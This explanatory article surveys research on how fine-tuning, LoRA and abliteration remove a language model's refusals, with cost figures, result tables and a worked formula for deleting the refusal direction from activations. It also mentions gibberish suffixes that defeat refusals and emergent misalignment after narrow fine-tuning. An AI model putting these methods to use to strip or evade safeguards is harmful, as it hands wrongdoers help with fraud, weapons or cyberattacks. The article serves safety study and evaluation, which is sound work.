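# Can fine-tuning remove a language model's reluctance to cause harm, and can the loss be detected?

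## What is a model's reluctance to cause harm?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. Most models that companies offer to the public decline some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons, and in ordinary use they do not propose harmful acts that nobody asked for. These two habits make up a model's reluctance to cause harm. Developers train the reluctance into the model, and it is stored in the weights (the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that determine the model's output) along with everything else the model has learned. Anyone who can change the weights can therefore change the reluctance, either by training the model a little further or by editing the numbers directly. It is harder to say what such a change removes, because "reluctance" covers several abilities and habits that arise at different points in training and need different tests.

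### Where refusals come from

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Its training text included plenty about crime and cruelty and people's objections to both, but nobody has yet trained it to reply as an assistant that refuses some requests.

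Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains a model on examples that each pair a request with a reply the developer considers good. For a harmful request, that reply is a refusal. Training lowers −log p(reply | request), which makes the reply more probable after that request.

Preference training usually follows, often using direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each example contains two replies to the same request, and training shifts probability from the rejected reply to the chosen one. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a way to create such pairs for safety training. The model writes three answers to a harmful request, and the request yields a pair only if one answer is a natural refusal (chosen) and another is an unsafe completion (rejected).

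The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, and training makes those that score highly more likely. The scores may come from a second model trained on people's ratings, or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the three stages in this order, with automatic checks in the last.

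Most developers publish only the finished model, so outsiders cannot see which training stage taught it to refuse. The OLMo family is an exception. Ettinger, Smith and Hajishirzi (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a release that includes every stage, checkpoint and data point, which is why so much research on individual training stages uses these models. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, put 60 harmful requests to five successive checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The base model rarely refused, but the checkpoint after instruction tuning and every later one refused nearly all of the requests.

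In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on the seven-billion-weight Olmo 3. They counted unsafe answers rather than refusals, using two public sets of harmful requests.

| Olmo 3 7B after | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruction tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
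| Preference training | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |

The share of harmful answers falls only during instruction tuning and rises slightly in the later stages. SORRY-Bench's own judge classifies more answers as harmful (55.4% after pretraining and 14.2% after instruction tuning), but the drop still occurs during instruction tuning. Reinforcement learning does not inherently teach refusal. In Olmo 3 variants that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, Latif and colleagues found that between 10.3% and 55.7% of answers on SORRY-Bench were unsafe, depending on what the training rewarded.

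All of this concerns one family of fairly small models, so it calls for some caution. Their training stages also differ in data as well as method. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million instruction examples and 150,000 preference pairs. Both sets include safety material. One safety collection, CoCoNot, supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs. If a developer held back all safety data until preference training, the drop would presumably come later.

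### Four senses of reluctance

A safety-trained model will probably decline a mildly harmful request such as "How can I read my flatmate's messages without her noticing?", and it may suggest talking to the flatmate instead. Four different things could cause or accompany that reply.

The first is harm recognition, meaning information inside the model that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, whether or not the model acts on it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that this is distinct from refusal. To test this, they added a question to each request, such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?", with "Certainly" as the reply for yes and "No" otherwise. Recognising harm then calls for "Certainly", a word that normally opens a helpful reply, while refusing calls for a word like "No", even though recognition and refusal usually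 go together.

A model could predict an action's likely consequences correctly and still approve of it, so judging harm to be wrong is a further step. This judgement can be tested by asking the model for a verdict instead of help, as in "Tom read his flatmate's messages in secret. Was that acceptable?" Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared moral verdicts with refusals in several open models. In Olmo 3, an internal edit that reduced refusals from 25% of the test requests to none barely changed the moral judgement score, which went from 0.75 to 0.73. In Meta's Llama 3.1, removing refusal lowered the accuracy of moral judgement from 0.75 to 0.60. Refusal can therefore be removed with little effect on moral judgement in some models, but not in all.

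Refusal means explicitly declining a request. It is the easiest of the four to observe, since it only requires sending the flatmate question and reading the reply. Its rough opposite is harmful compliance, an answer that gives usable help.

Testing whether a model avoids harm that nobody asked for requires a situation with no harmful request. For example, a tester might ask the model for ideas for a dull evening and see whether it suggests going through a flatmate's phone. Or the tester might have it tidy files on a shared laptop, with the flatmate's messages open in another window, and see whether it leaves them alone. One way this restraint can fail is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving bad medical advice, becomes harmful more broadly.

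A model can lose some of these behaviours and keep others: recognizing harm, refusing to help with it, and not suggesting it unprompted. For example, a model could correctly answer that reading a flatmate's private messages would harm the flatmate, then explain in the next conversation how to get into the flatmate's phone. Recognition often remains after refusal is lost. Another model might refuse any request that mentions private messages, even from someone trying to recover their own, which shows refusal with little recognition of harm. A third could refuse every request for help snooping on a flatmate, yet suggest snooping unprompted as a way to pass the evening.

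Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, give evidence that models use different weights to write harmful answers than to recognise harmful requests. They set to zero the weights that contribute most to writing harmful answers, about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total. The models largely stopped producing usable harmful answers, even under techniques that normally get round refusals, but could still detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Zeroing those weights did not reduce emergent misalignment, which suggests that unprompted harm depends on something else. A model that cannot write a competent harmful answer looks safe on many tests even if it is willing to write one, so inability is easy to mistake for reluctance.

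### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on a few thousand discharge letters so that it writes in the house style. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, set out the usual procedure as a search for a change Δθ to the weights θ that minimises

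−Σ log p(reply | request; θ + Δθ)

over the new examples. No term in that sum concerns the model's behaviour on anything else. If the change that best fits the discharge letters also alters the reply to the flatmate question, the procedure has no means of noticing. To find out, researchers have to test the result against the original model, that is, the safety-trained model as it stood before the fine-tune.

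Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and needs a lot of memory. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which needs less. A model's weights are stored in large matrices, or tables of numbers. LoRA freezes each original matrix W and trains only a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a "rank" of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, and together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. B starts as all zeros, so training starts from the original model.

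For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues reduced the file produced by each fine-tune from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Permanently adding BA to W afterwards gives a model of the same size and speed as the original.

### Activations, directions and probes

A model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token, changes it and passes it on. These lists are called activations. The small OLMo 2 model that Labunets tested has 16 layers and lists of 2,048 numbers, so the final token of the flatmate question produces 16 lists, one per layer.

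A list of 2,048 numbers is also a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and researchers look for directions in that space that correspond to a property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful. They commonly average the activations over many harmful requests and subtract the average over many harmless ones. In two dimensions, if harmful requests average (5, 1) and harmless ones average (2, 1), the direction is (3, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number.

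Labunets obtains the refusal direction by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Reblitz-Richardson instead subtracts the average for accepted requests from the average for refused ones, which fits the name "refusal direction" better. The two methods give the same result in a model that refuses all harmful requests and no others. They can differ in a model that recognises harm but helps anyway, and fine-tuning can produce such a model.

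Researchers can test whether a direction has any effect by adding it to the activations while the model runs. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that adding the refusal direction made models decline harmless requests, including one about the health benefits of yoga. Zhao and colleagues ran this kind of test with their added question about harm. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction switched the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

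Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align in direction, regardless of their length. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. For example, (3, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart and score 0.71. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always score close to 0, so even a low score can be meaningful. Reblitz-Richardson measured 0.155 between the refusal direction of the finished Olmo 3 and its closest counterpart in the base model, a weak similarity but well above the roughly 0.012 expected by chance. The model's representation of moral content had settled by the end of pretraining, and its cosine similarity to that earlier version stayed at about 0.76 through all the later stages. Like the behavioural measurements, these internal measurements indicate that post-training built most of the refusal mechanism on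 top of moral content that was already there.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. It might give the flatmate question 0.9 and a request for a lasagne recipe 0.1. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activation, but the model may not use it when writing its reply.

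Researchers usually measure a probe's success by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that the probe scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the harmful request scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

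### Measuring refusal and harmful compliance

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model explicitly declines, and the harmful compliance rate is the share that it answers with usable help. Both rates depend on a judge, which is a model or rule that labels the answers, and judges can be badly wrong. The simplest rule searches for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* used such a rule to detect refusals but added a separate classifier for harmful content, because a phrase search cannot show whether an answer is harmful, or even coherent.

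The two rates need not add up to one. Some answers neither refuse nor help: the model lectures on privacy, misreads the question or trails off into nonsense. The grading instructions of Latif and colleagues count all of these as safe, so the 39% of unsafe answers from the Olmo 3 base model does not mean that it refused the other 61%. Other answers do both. A reply may open with an apology and then give the steps anyway, and a model that writes out its reasoning may put the harmful details there before declining in its final answer. In general,

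refusal rate + harmful compliance rate = 1 − (share that do neither) + (share that do both).

Suppose that of 100 answers, 60 are clean refusals, 5 apologise and then help, 20 simply help, and 15 do neither. The refusal rate is 65% and the harmful compliance rate is 25%, because the 5 answers that apologise and then help count towards both. The rates add up to 90% because the last 15 answers count towards neither. Fine-tuning that turned 30 of the clean refusals into nonsense would halve the number of clean refusals without making the model more useful to a wrongdoer.

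Graded scores try to capture that usefulness. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built theirs after trying to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for getting harmful answers out of GPT-4 by translating the requests into Scots Gaelic. The answers they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. In StrongREJECT a judge model marks whether the answer refuses (0 or 1) and grades from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. With the two grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

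score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A refusal scores 0. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 1) / 2, or about 0.88. The score depends on both willingness and ability, so a low score alone does not show which is missing.

A fluent but false answer could also get a high grade for being convincing. Under the instructions reproduced in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the judge must choose the higher grade when in doubt. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) replaced the grade for convincingness with one for correctness, in which a 5 means that someone following the answer would almost certainly succeed.

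Qi and colleagues instead scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. They reported both the average score and the harmfulness rate, which is the share of answers that received a 5. A model whose answers all received a 4 would have a high average but a harmfulness rate of zero.

Unprompted harm has to be measured separately from refusals, because there is no harmful request to refuse. Orgad and colleagues asked narrowly fine-tuned models open-ended questions and had a judge rate the answers for alignment and coherence. They counted a misaligned answer only if it fell outside the subject of the fine-tuning, so that bad medical advice from a model trained on bad medical advice would not be mistaken for a broader change.

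## How much fine-tuning removes refusals?

Removing refusals on purpose takes very little fine-tuning. In 2023, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main commercial models, on ten examples made it give harmful answers to most of the requests in a safety test, and cost less than 20 cents. Harmless training data can also weaken refusals, by anything from almost nothing to nearly as much as deliberate removal, depending on the model, the data and the training method.

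### Deliberate removal

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. They could change GPT-3.5 Turbo only through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, while Meta had released Llama 2-Chat for anyone to download. They tested both models on 330 different harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. The table gives the harmfulness rate, the share of answers with the worst score.

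| Harmful examples in training | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2-Chat 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuning on ten examples had almost as much effect as fine-tuning on a hundred. Llama 2-Chat needed more examples, but ten, used in five weight updates, still brought half its answers to the worst score. Ten examples can hardly cover 11 kinds of misuse, so the models were now helping with requests quite unlike those in training, not just repeating a few memorised harmful answers.

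Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service can screen customers' training data, but this screening has missed some harmful fine-tunes. Open-weight models have no provider to screen the data.

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, used LoRA to fine-tune the largest Llama 2-Chat model on a single graphics processor. They spent less than $200, including the cost of generating the training data. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), and the fine-tuned model refused 5 (0.6%). Including another 103 requests about copyright, a subject missing from the training data, raises the fine-tuned model's refusal rate to 1.9%. This implies about a dozen refusals among the 103, so the loss of refusals was slightly less complete on the new subject.

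The fine-tune did not visibly reduce the model's general ability. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, went from 62% to 63%. The main result only counts refusals, though. Lermen and colleagues searched the 886 answers for stock refusal phrases and had a person read them all for refusals the search had missed, but they did not grade how useful the answers would be to a wrongdoer.

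Larger commercial models were not much harder to change. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which Zhan and colleagues removed GPT-4's safeguards by fine-tuning it on 340 examples.

### Developers' worst-case tests

If anyone with a few hundred dollars can remove a model's refusals, the refusal rate of the released version is a poor guide to the harm the model could do. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made this criticism of earlier open releases in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. To address the problem before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, they gave the larger one further reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while scores held up on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

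That quickly dealt with the refusals, and most of the study examines what gpt-oss could do without them. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model extensively but not build one like it from scratch. They played this attacker themselves, using OpenAI's own training methods to make the model as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

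Refusals can hide a model's ability. The released model scored zero on a set of free-response biology questions because it refused to answer, but after retraining it beat the human expert baseline. It still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Overall, the retrained models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the larger model did not reach High in either area.

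So the case for releasing gpt-oss rested on its limited ability and on the existence of other open models nearly as good, not on its refusals surviving fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not retrain the other open models in the same way, and so underestimated what an attacker could get out of them.

A year later, developers could no longer count on models having limited ability. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build complete cyberattacks on its own. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the figures for one test, in which the model had to write a full exploit of a known bug in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview,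 a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release because of this ability.

GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak to begin with. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that once the researchers had removed the restrictions, the model complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. Vonk puts the cost of removal at about $1,200, which is several times what Lermen and colleagues spent on Llama 2-Chat but still within reach of a private individual. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and does not publish its own weights, so it has some interest in the finding. However, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also singled out GLM-5.3 among open-weight models for its cyber capabilities earlier that month.

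### Damage from harmless data

Most people who fine-tune a model aren't trying to remove its refusals. To test how ordinary fine-tuning affects refusals, Qi and colleagues trained their two models on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of everyday instructions with answers. After one pass through Alpaca, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2-Chat. Dolly raised the rates somewhat less, to 23.9% and 12.1%.

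Whichever dataset they were fine-tuned on, both models complied more often with requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than with requests of other kinds. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these subjects less thoroughly, or that the pretraining text may be the cause. A safety test that concentrates on other subjects would understate the loss of refusals.

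Fraser and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer and smaller models, Llama 3.2 with one billion weights and Mistral with seven billion. They used LoRA, took 14,624 examples from each dataset, and ran every fine-tune five times with different random seeds. In every case, the models fulfilled a substantially larger share of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench after fine-tuning, though the size of the increase varied with the seed.

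Fine-tuning on narrower tasks can also make models less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, though harmful training data caused a larger loss. Maths problems have nothing to do with whether to help with fraud, so the subject of the training data cannot be the whole explanation. Fraser and colleagues also cite work in which training models to write out long chains of reasoning increased the risks more than ordinary fine-tuning did.

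In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the largest accidental losses. They trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion) on either 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. They also made versions of each model with extra safety training, using about 10,000 more refusals, before the Alpaca training. The table gives the share of unsafe answers on Qi and colleagues' benchmark.

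| Model | Before | Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | Full fine-tuning, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1, extra refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5, extra refusals | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

With full fine-tuning, a hundred harmless examples did about as much damage as a hundred harmful ones had done to Llama 2-Chat. The extra refusals lowered the starting rate to zero but gave little protection afterwards.

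I would not set these figures directly beside those of Qi and colleagues.

Guo and colleagues counted every answer that their judge labelled unsafe, while Qi and colleagues counted only answers given the worst score. Guo and colleagues also trained more aggressively, which damaged much more than Llama's refusals. Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, on an exam where guessing gives 25%. Qwen2.5 is better evidence that refusals are especially fragile, because after 100 examples its MMLU score had fallen only from 74.3% to 69.7%, while its unsafe answers had risen from 7.3% to 63.6%.

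### When harmless data does little damage

The table shows very different results for LoRA. After 100 examples, both standard models gave slightly fewer unsafe answers than before fine-tuning, and Qwen2.5 had barely changed even after 5,000. LoRA restricts how the weights can change, which seems to preserve refusals when the dataset is small and harmless.

LoRA gives only limited protection. Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers 44.8% of the time after LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, and the losses reported in *RefusalGuard* and by Fraser and colleagues also came from LoRA fine-tunes. Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to remove nearly all of Llama 2-Chat's refusals, so it offers no defence against training data chosen to remove them.

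The effect of fine-tuning also depends on how much the training answers differ from what the model would have written. Fraser and colleagues had Llama 3.2 answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions itself, then fine-tuned it on those answers. The model ended up only slightly more harmful than it was originally, and far less harmful than when it was trained on the datasets' own answers. With the Dolly questions, harmfulness even fell after the first pass. A model already gives a high probability to its own replies, so training on them tends to change the weights less.

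Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful answers. More passes through the data did not always increase harmfulness in their experiments, perhaps because an overtrained model also writes poorer answers to harmful requests. Fraser and colleagues found that with more passes, harmfulness either kept rising or stayed at its raised level.

### Why harmless training weakens refusals

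Qi and colleagues suggested that one cause is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists a related explanation called "elasticity", the idea that a model under further training tends to return towards its earlier behaviour because pretraining used far more data than safety training did.

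The experiment with self-written answers supports a version of this, since unfamiliar answers caused most of the damage. But Fraser and colleagues doubt that the models had much new knowledge to learn, because they already knew how to answer general questions. The answers may have been unfamiliar in format or style instead.

The evidence suggests that fine-tuning does not erase what a model learned about refusing. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0% after a fine-tune on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 were enough after a fine-tune on 5,000. They also tried starting each reply with a fixed apology, without changing the weights. This cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with 10,000 extra refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in a version with only 256. An apology contains no information about which requests are harmful, so much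 of the original training must have survived. The repair with ten examples is weaker evidence, because so few examples might just teach a model to refuse more of everything. The general exams used to check for side effects are not designed to measure that.

Another explanation is that a new task may need to change some of the weights that refusals depend on. Researchers test this by comparing the gradients of harmless and harmful training examples. An example's gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, giving the direction in which a small change to the weights would most increase the probability of the example's reply. If a harmless example's gradient points the same way as a harmful one's, training on the harmless example should make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

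Guo and colleagues used two published methods to rank Alpaca examples by this kind of conflict with safety, then trained Llama 3.1 on the 100 with the least conflict. After training, 52.7% of answers were unsafe with the first method's examples and 66.7% with the second's, compared with 76.2% with 100 random examples. But for the version with 10,000 extra refusals, the second method's low-conflict examples led to more unsafe answers than random ones did, 70.6% against 63.4%. The degree of conflict therefore seems to affect how bad the loss is, but avoiding the worst examples does not prevent it.

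A subtler form of the overlap argument is that refusals depend on very few directions in the space of weights, so that almost any update can disturb them. To measure this, Guo and colleagues took the gradient g of log p(refusal | request) for 100 harmful requests and averaged the products:

F = (1/N) Σ g gᵀ

The largest eigenvalue of F measures how strongly refusals respond to a change in the most sensitive direction. For a model with two weights and two requests, whose gradients are (3, 1) and (3, −1), F would have eigenvalues 9 and 1, so 90% of the sensitivity would lie along the first weight. In the real model, the top direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions. After the harmless fine-tune, the largest eigenvalue in part of the final layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions.

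The concentration is a real difference between the two skills. The 11.2-fold rise is harder to interpret. The gradient of a reply's log-probability is small when the model is nearly certain to give that reply, and it grows as the reply becomes unlikely. A model that has stopped refusing would therefore show some rise whatever the cause, so the rise may partly reflect the loss of refusals rather than explain it.

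The remaining explanation is that fine-tuning gradually makes the model more compliant. Everyday instruction data consists of requests that get an answer, so each example makes answering slightly more likely, and this tendency may carry over to harmful requests. *DataShield* (2026) proposes this as the main way harmless fine-tuning weakens safety, building on Zhao and colleagues' finding that harm recognition and refusal are separate.

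Guo and colleagues found evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data leaves a model's tendency to refuse in place but outweighs it with a stronger tendency to comply. They converted the activations after each layer into scores for possible next words, as if that layer were the last, and compared words that open a refusal with words that open a helpful reply. In the original model, the refusal words overtook the helpful ones in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal words' scores still rose from layer to layer, but the helpful words' scores rose earlier and went higher.

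Copying the final layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This was nearly bound to work, because almost no computation remains after the final layer. Copying the activations of earlier layers had less effect, which is more informative because it suggests that much of the change happens in the later layers.

Drift towards compliance best explains these results, but practice at complying is apparently not enough by itself. The training also has to change the weights substantially. The answers that Llama 3.2 wrote for itself were presumably also helpful replies to harmless questions, yet training on them did little damage. Guo and colleagues studied only models with seven or eight billion weights, so it is unclear whether the largest models lose their refusals in the same way.

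### How common refusal-stripped models are

Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for repositories with words such as "uncensored" in their names, tags or descriptions. By September 2025, the search for *Uncensored AI in the Wild* had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, with at least 43.1 million downloads in total. Most of the repositories hold a single model, so they make up a small share of the more than two million models on the site. Their total downloads are close to the 38.4 million of one popular small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

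The number of distinct refusal-stripped models could be higher or lower than the search results suggest. The search terms included "roleplay", which need not mean that anyone removed refusals, and many repositories hold repackaged copies, with 1,593 of them in a single account. But a keyword search also misses any model whose maker does not advertise the change. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) tries to address this problem by tracing how models descend from one another through fine-tuning, merging and compression.

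Sokhansanj also tested whether the labels were accurate by giving 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models and 5 originals. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the originals with 19.2%. These averages count partial help as compliance and do not compare each modified model with its own original. One original, a DeepSeek model, complied with 39%, which raised the originals' average. Some requests concerned material that Chinese rules restrict, such as content affecting "social stability", which many people elsewhere would not call harmful. For plainly harmful instructions, such as help with fraud, compliance was about zero among the originals and more than 75% among the modified models. Larger models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones.

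Later counts use different search terms, so they don't show whether the total has grown. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". This is fewer than Sokhansanj found, but the search used far fewer terms. In early October the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose maker had marketed it for offensive hacking, but left up others with similar descriptions.

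WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* counts more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Makers of these models edit the weights directly, and the report links the increase to this recently becoming much easier.

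## What does deleting the refusal direction do?

The makers of abliterated models rely on a finding from the 2024 paper *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues examined 13 open chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights, and in each they found a single direction in activation space that controlled refusal. Adding it made the model decline harmless requests, and removing it made the model help with harmful ones. Removing the direction requires no training and no examples of harmful answers. The researchers put the computing cost at less than $5 for a model with 70 billion weights.

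Later work largely confirms that deleting one direction is enough to remove most refusals from a chat model. It has also found many other directions that work, and some models in which removal works less well.

### The arithmetic of removal

Like Labunets, Arditi and colleagues subtracted the average activation on harmless requests (ν) from the average on harmful ones (μ). Scaling the difference d to length 1 gives the direction r:

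d = μ − ν  and  r = d / |d|

There are many such differences, because a model computes activations at many points. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that best controlled refusal while changing little else.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (7, 9) for harmful requests and (4, 5) for harmless ones. The difference between the averages is d = (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing d by 5 gives r = (0.6, 0.8). Adding d to the harmless average gives the harmful average, which is why adding the direction can make a model refuse a harmless request.

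To remove the direction from an activation h, first compute h·r, which measures how far h extends along r, and then subtract that much of r:

h′ = h − (h·r) r

For r = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 10), h·r = 5 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 = 11. Subtracting 11r = (6.6, 8.8) from h leaves h′ = (−1.6, 1.2). h′ has no component along r, since h′·r = −1.6 × 0.6 + 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.

An activation of (−1, 2) ends up at the same point, because it differs from (5, 10) only along r. Later parts of the model then can't distinguish the two. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, so two requests still differ in the other directions, and the model can still understand and answer each one.

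The formula sets the component along r to zero, but this component is usually nonzero for harmless requests too. In the example, the average component is 11.4 for harmful requests and 6.4 for harmless ones, and both become 0. Removal therefore also disturbs the processing of harmless requests somewhat. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) describes later versions of the edit that try to leave the harmless part alone.

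Because the subtraction is linear, applying it once to the weights that produce the activations has the same effect as applying it to the activations each time the model runs. Permanently changing the weights in this way is called abliteration.

### Results in chat models

Arditi and colleagues tested some of the edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and had a classifier judge the answers. Three Qwen models gave harmful answers to 78–84% of the requests, up from 7–10% before the edit.

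Three edited Llama 2 models gave harmful answers to only 4% to 23% of harmful requests when they ran with their standard system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Without it, they did so for 61% to 80%. Llama 2's system prompt, unlike Qwen's, contains explicit safety guidelines. Further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggested that this difference in wording does not fully explain why the edited Llama models still refused, and that the two families may differ in how they respond to system prompts generally.

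The edit had little effect on most general abilities. The largest Llama 3 model scored 79.9% on MMLU before the edit and 79.8% after. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. The test covers misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the refusal direction could represent harm or danger as much as refusal, because it separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They call their result an existence proof because it shows that such a direction exists, but not that theirs is the best or only one.

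They also have some evidence that the direction matters in an unedited model. Certain strings of apparent gibberish, added to the end of a harmful request, make a model comply. They tested only one such string, on the smallest Qwen model. It reduced the activations' alignment with the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high.

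### One direction, several, or a cone?

A model can have more than one direction that is enough to control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of taking the difference between two averages. Adding the direction had to make the model refuse and removing it had to make the model comply, with little change to its answers on harmless requests.

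They found whole cones of them. A cone here is the set of all mixtures

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0,

where the b's are directions at right angles to each other. All the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones of up to five dimensions whose directions controlled refusal, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones than smaller ones did.

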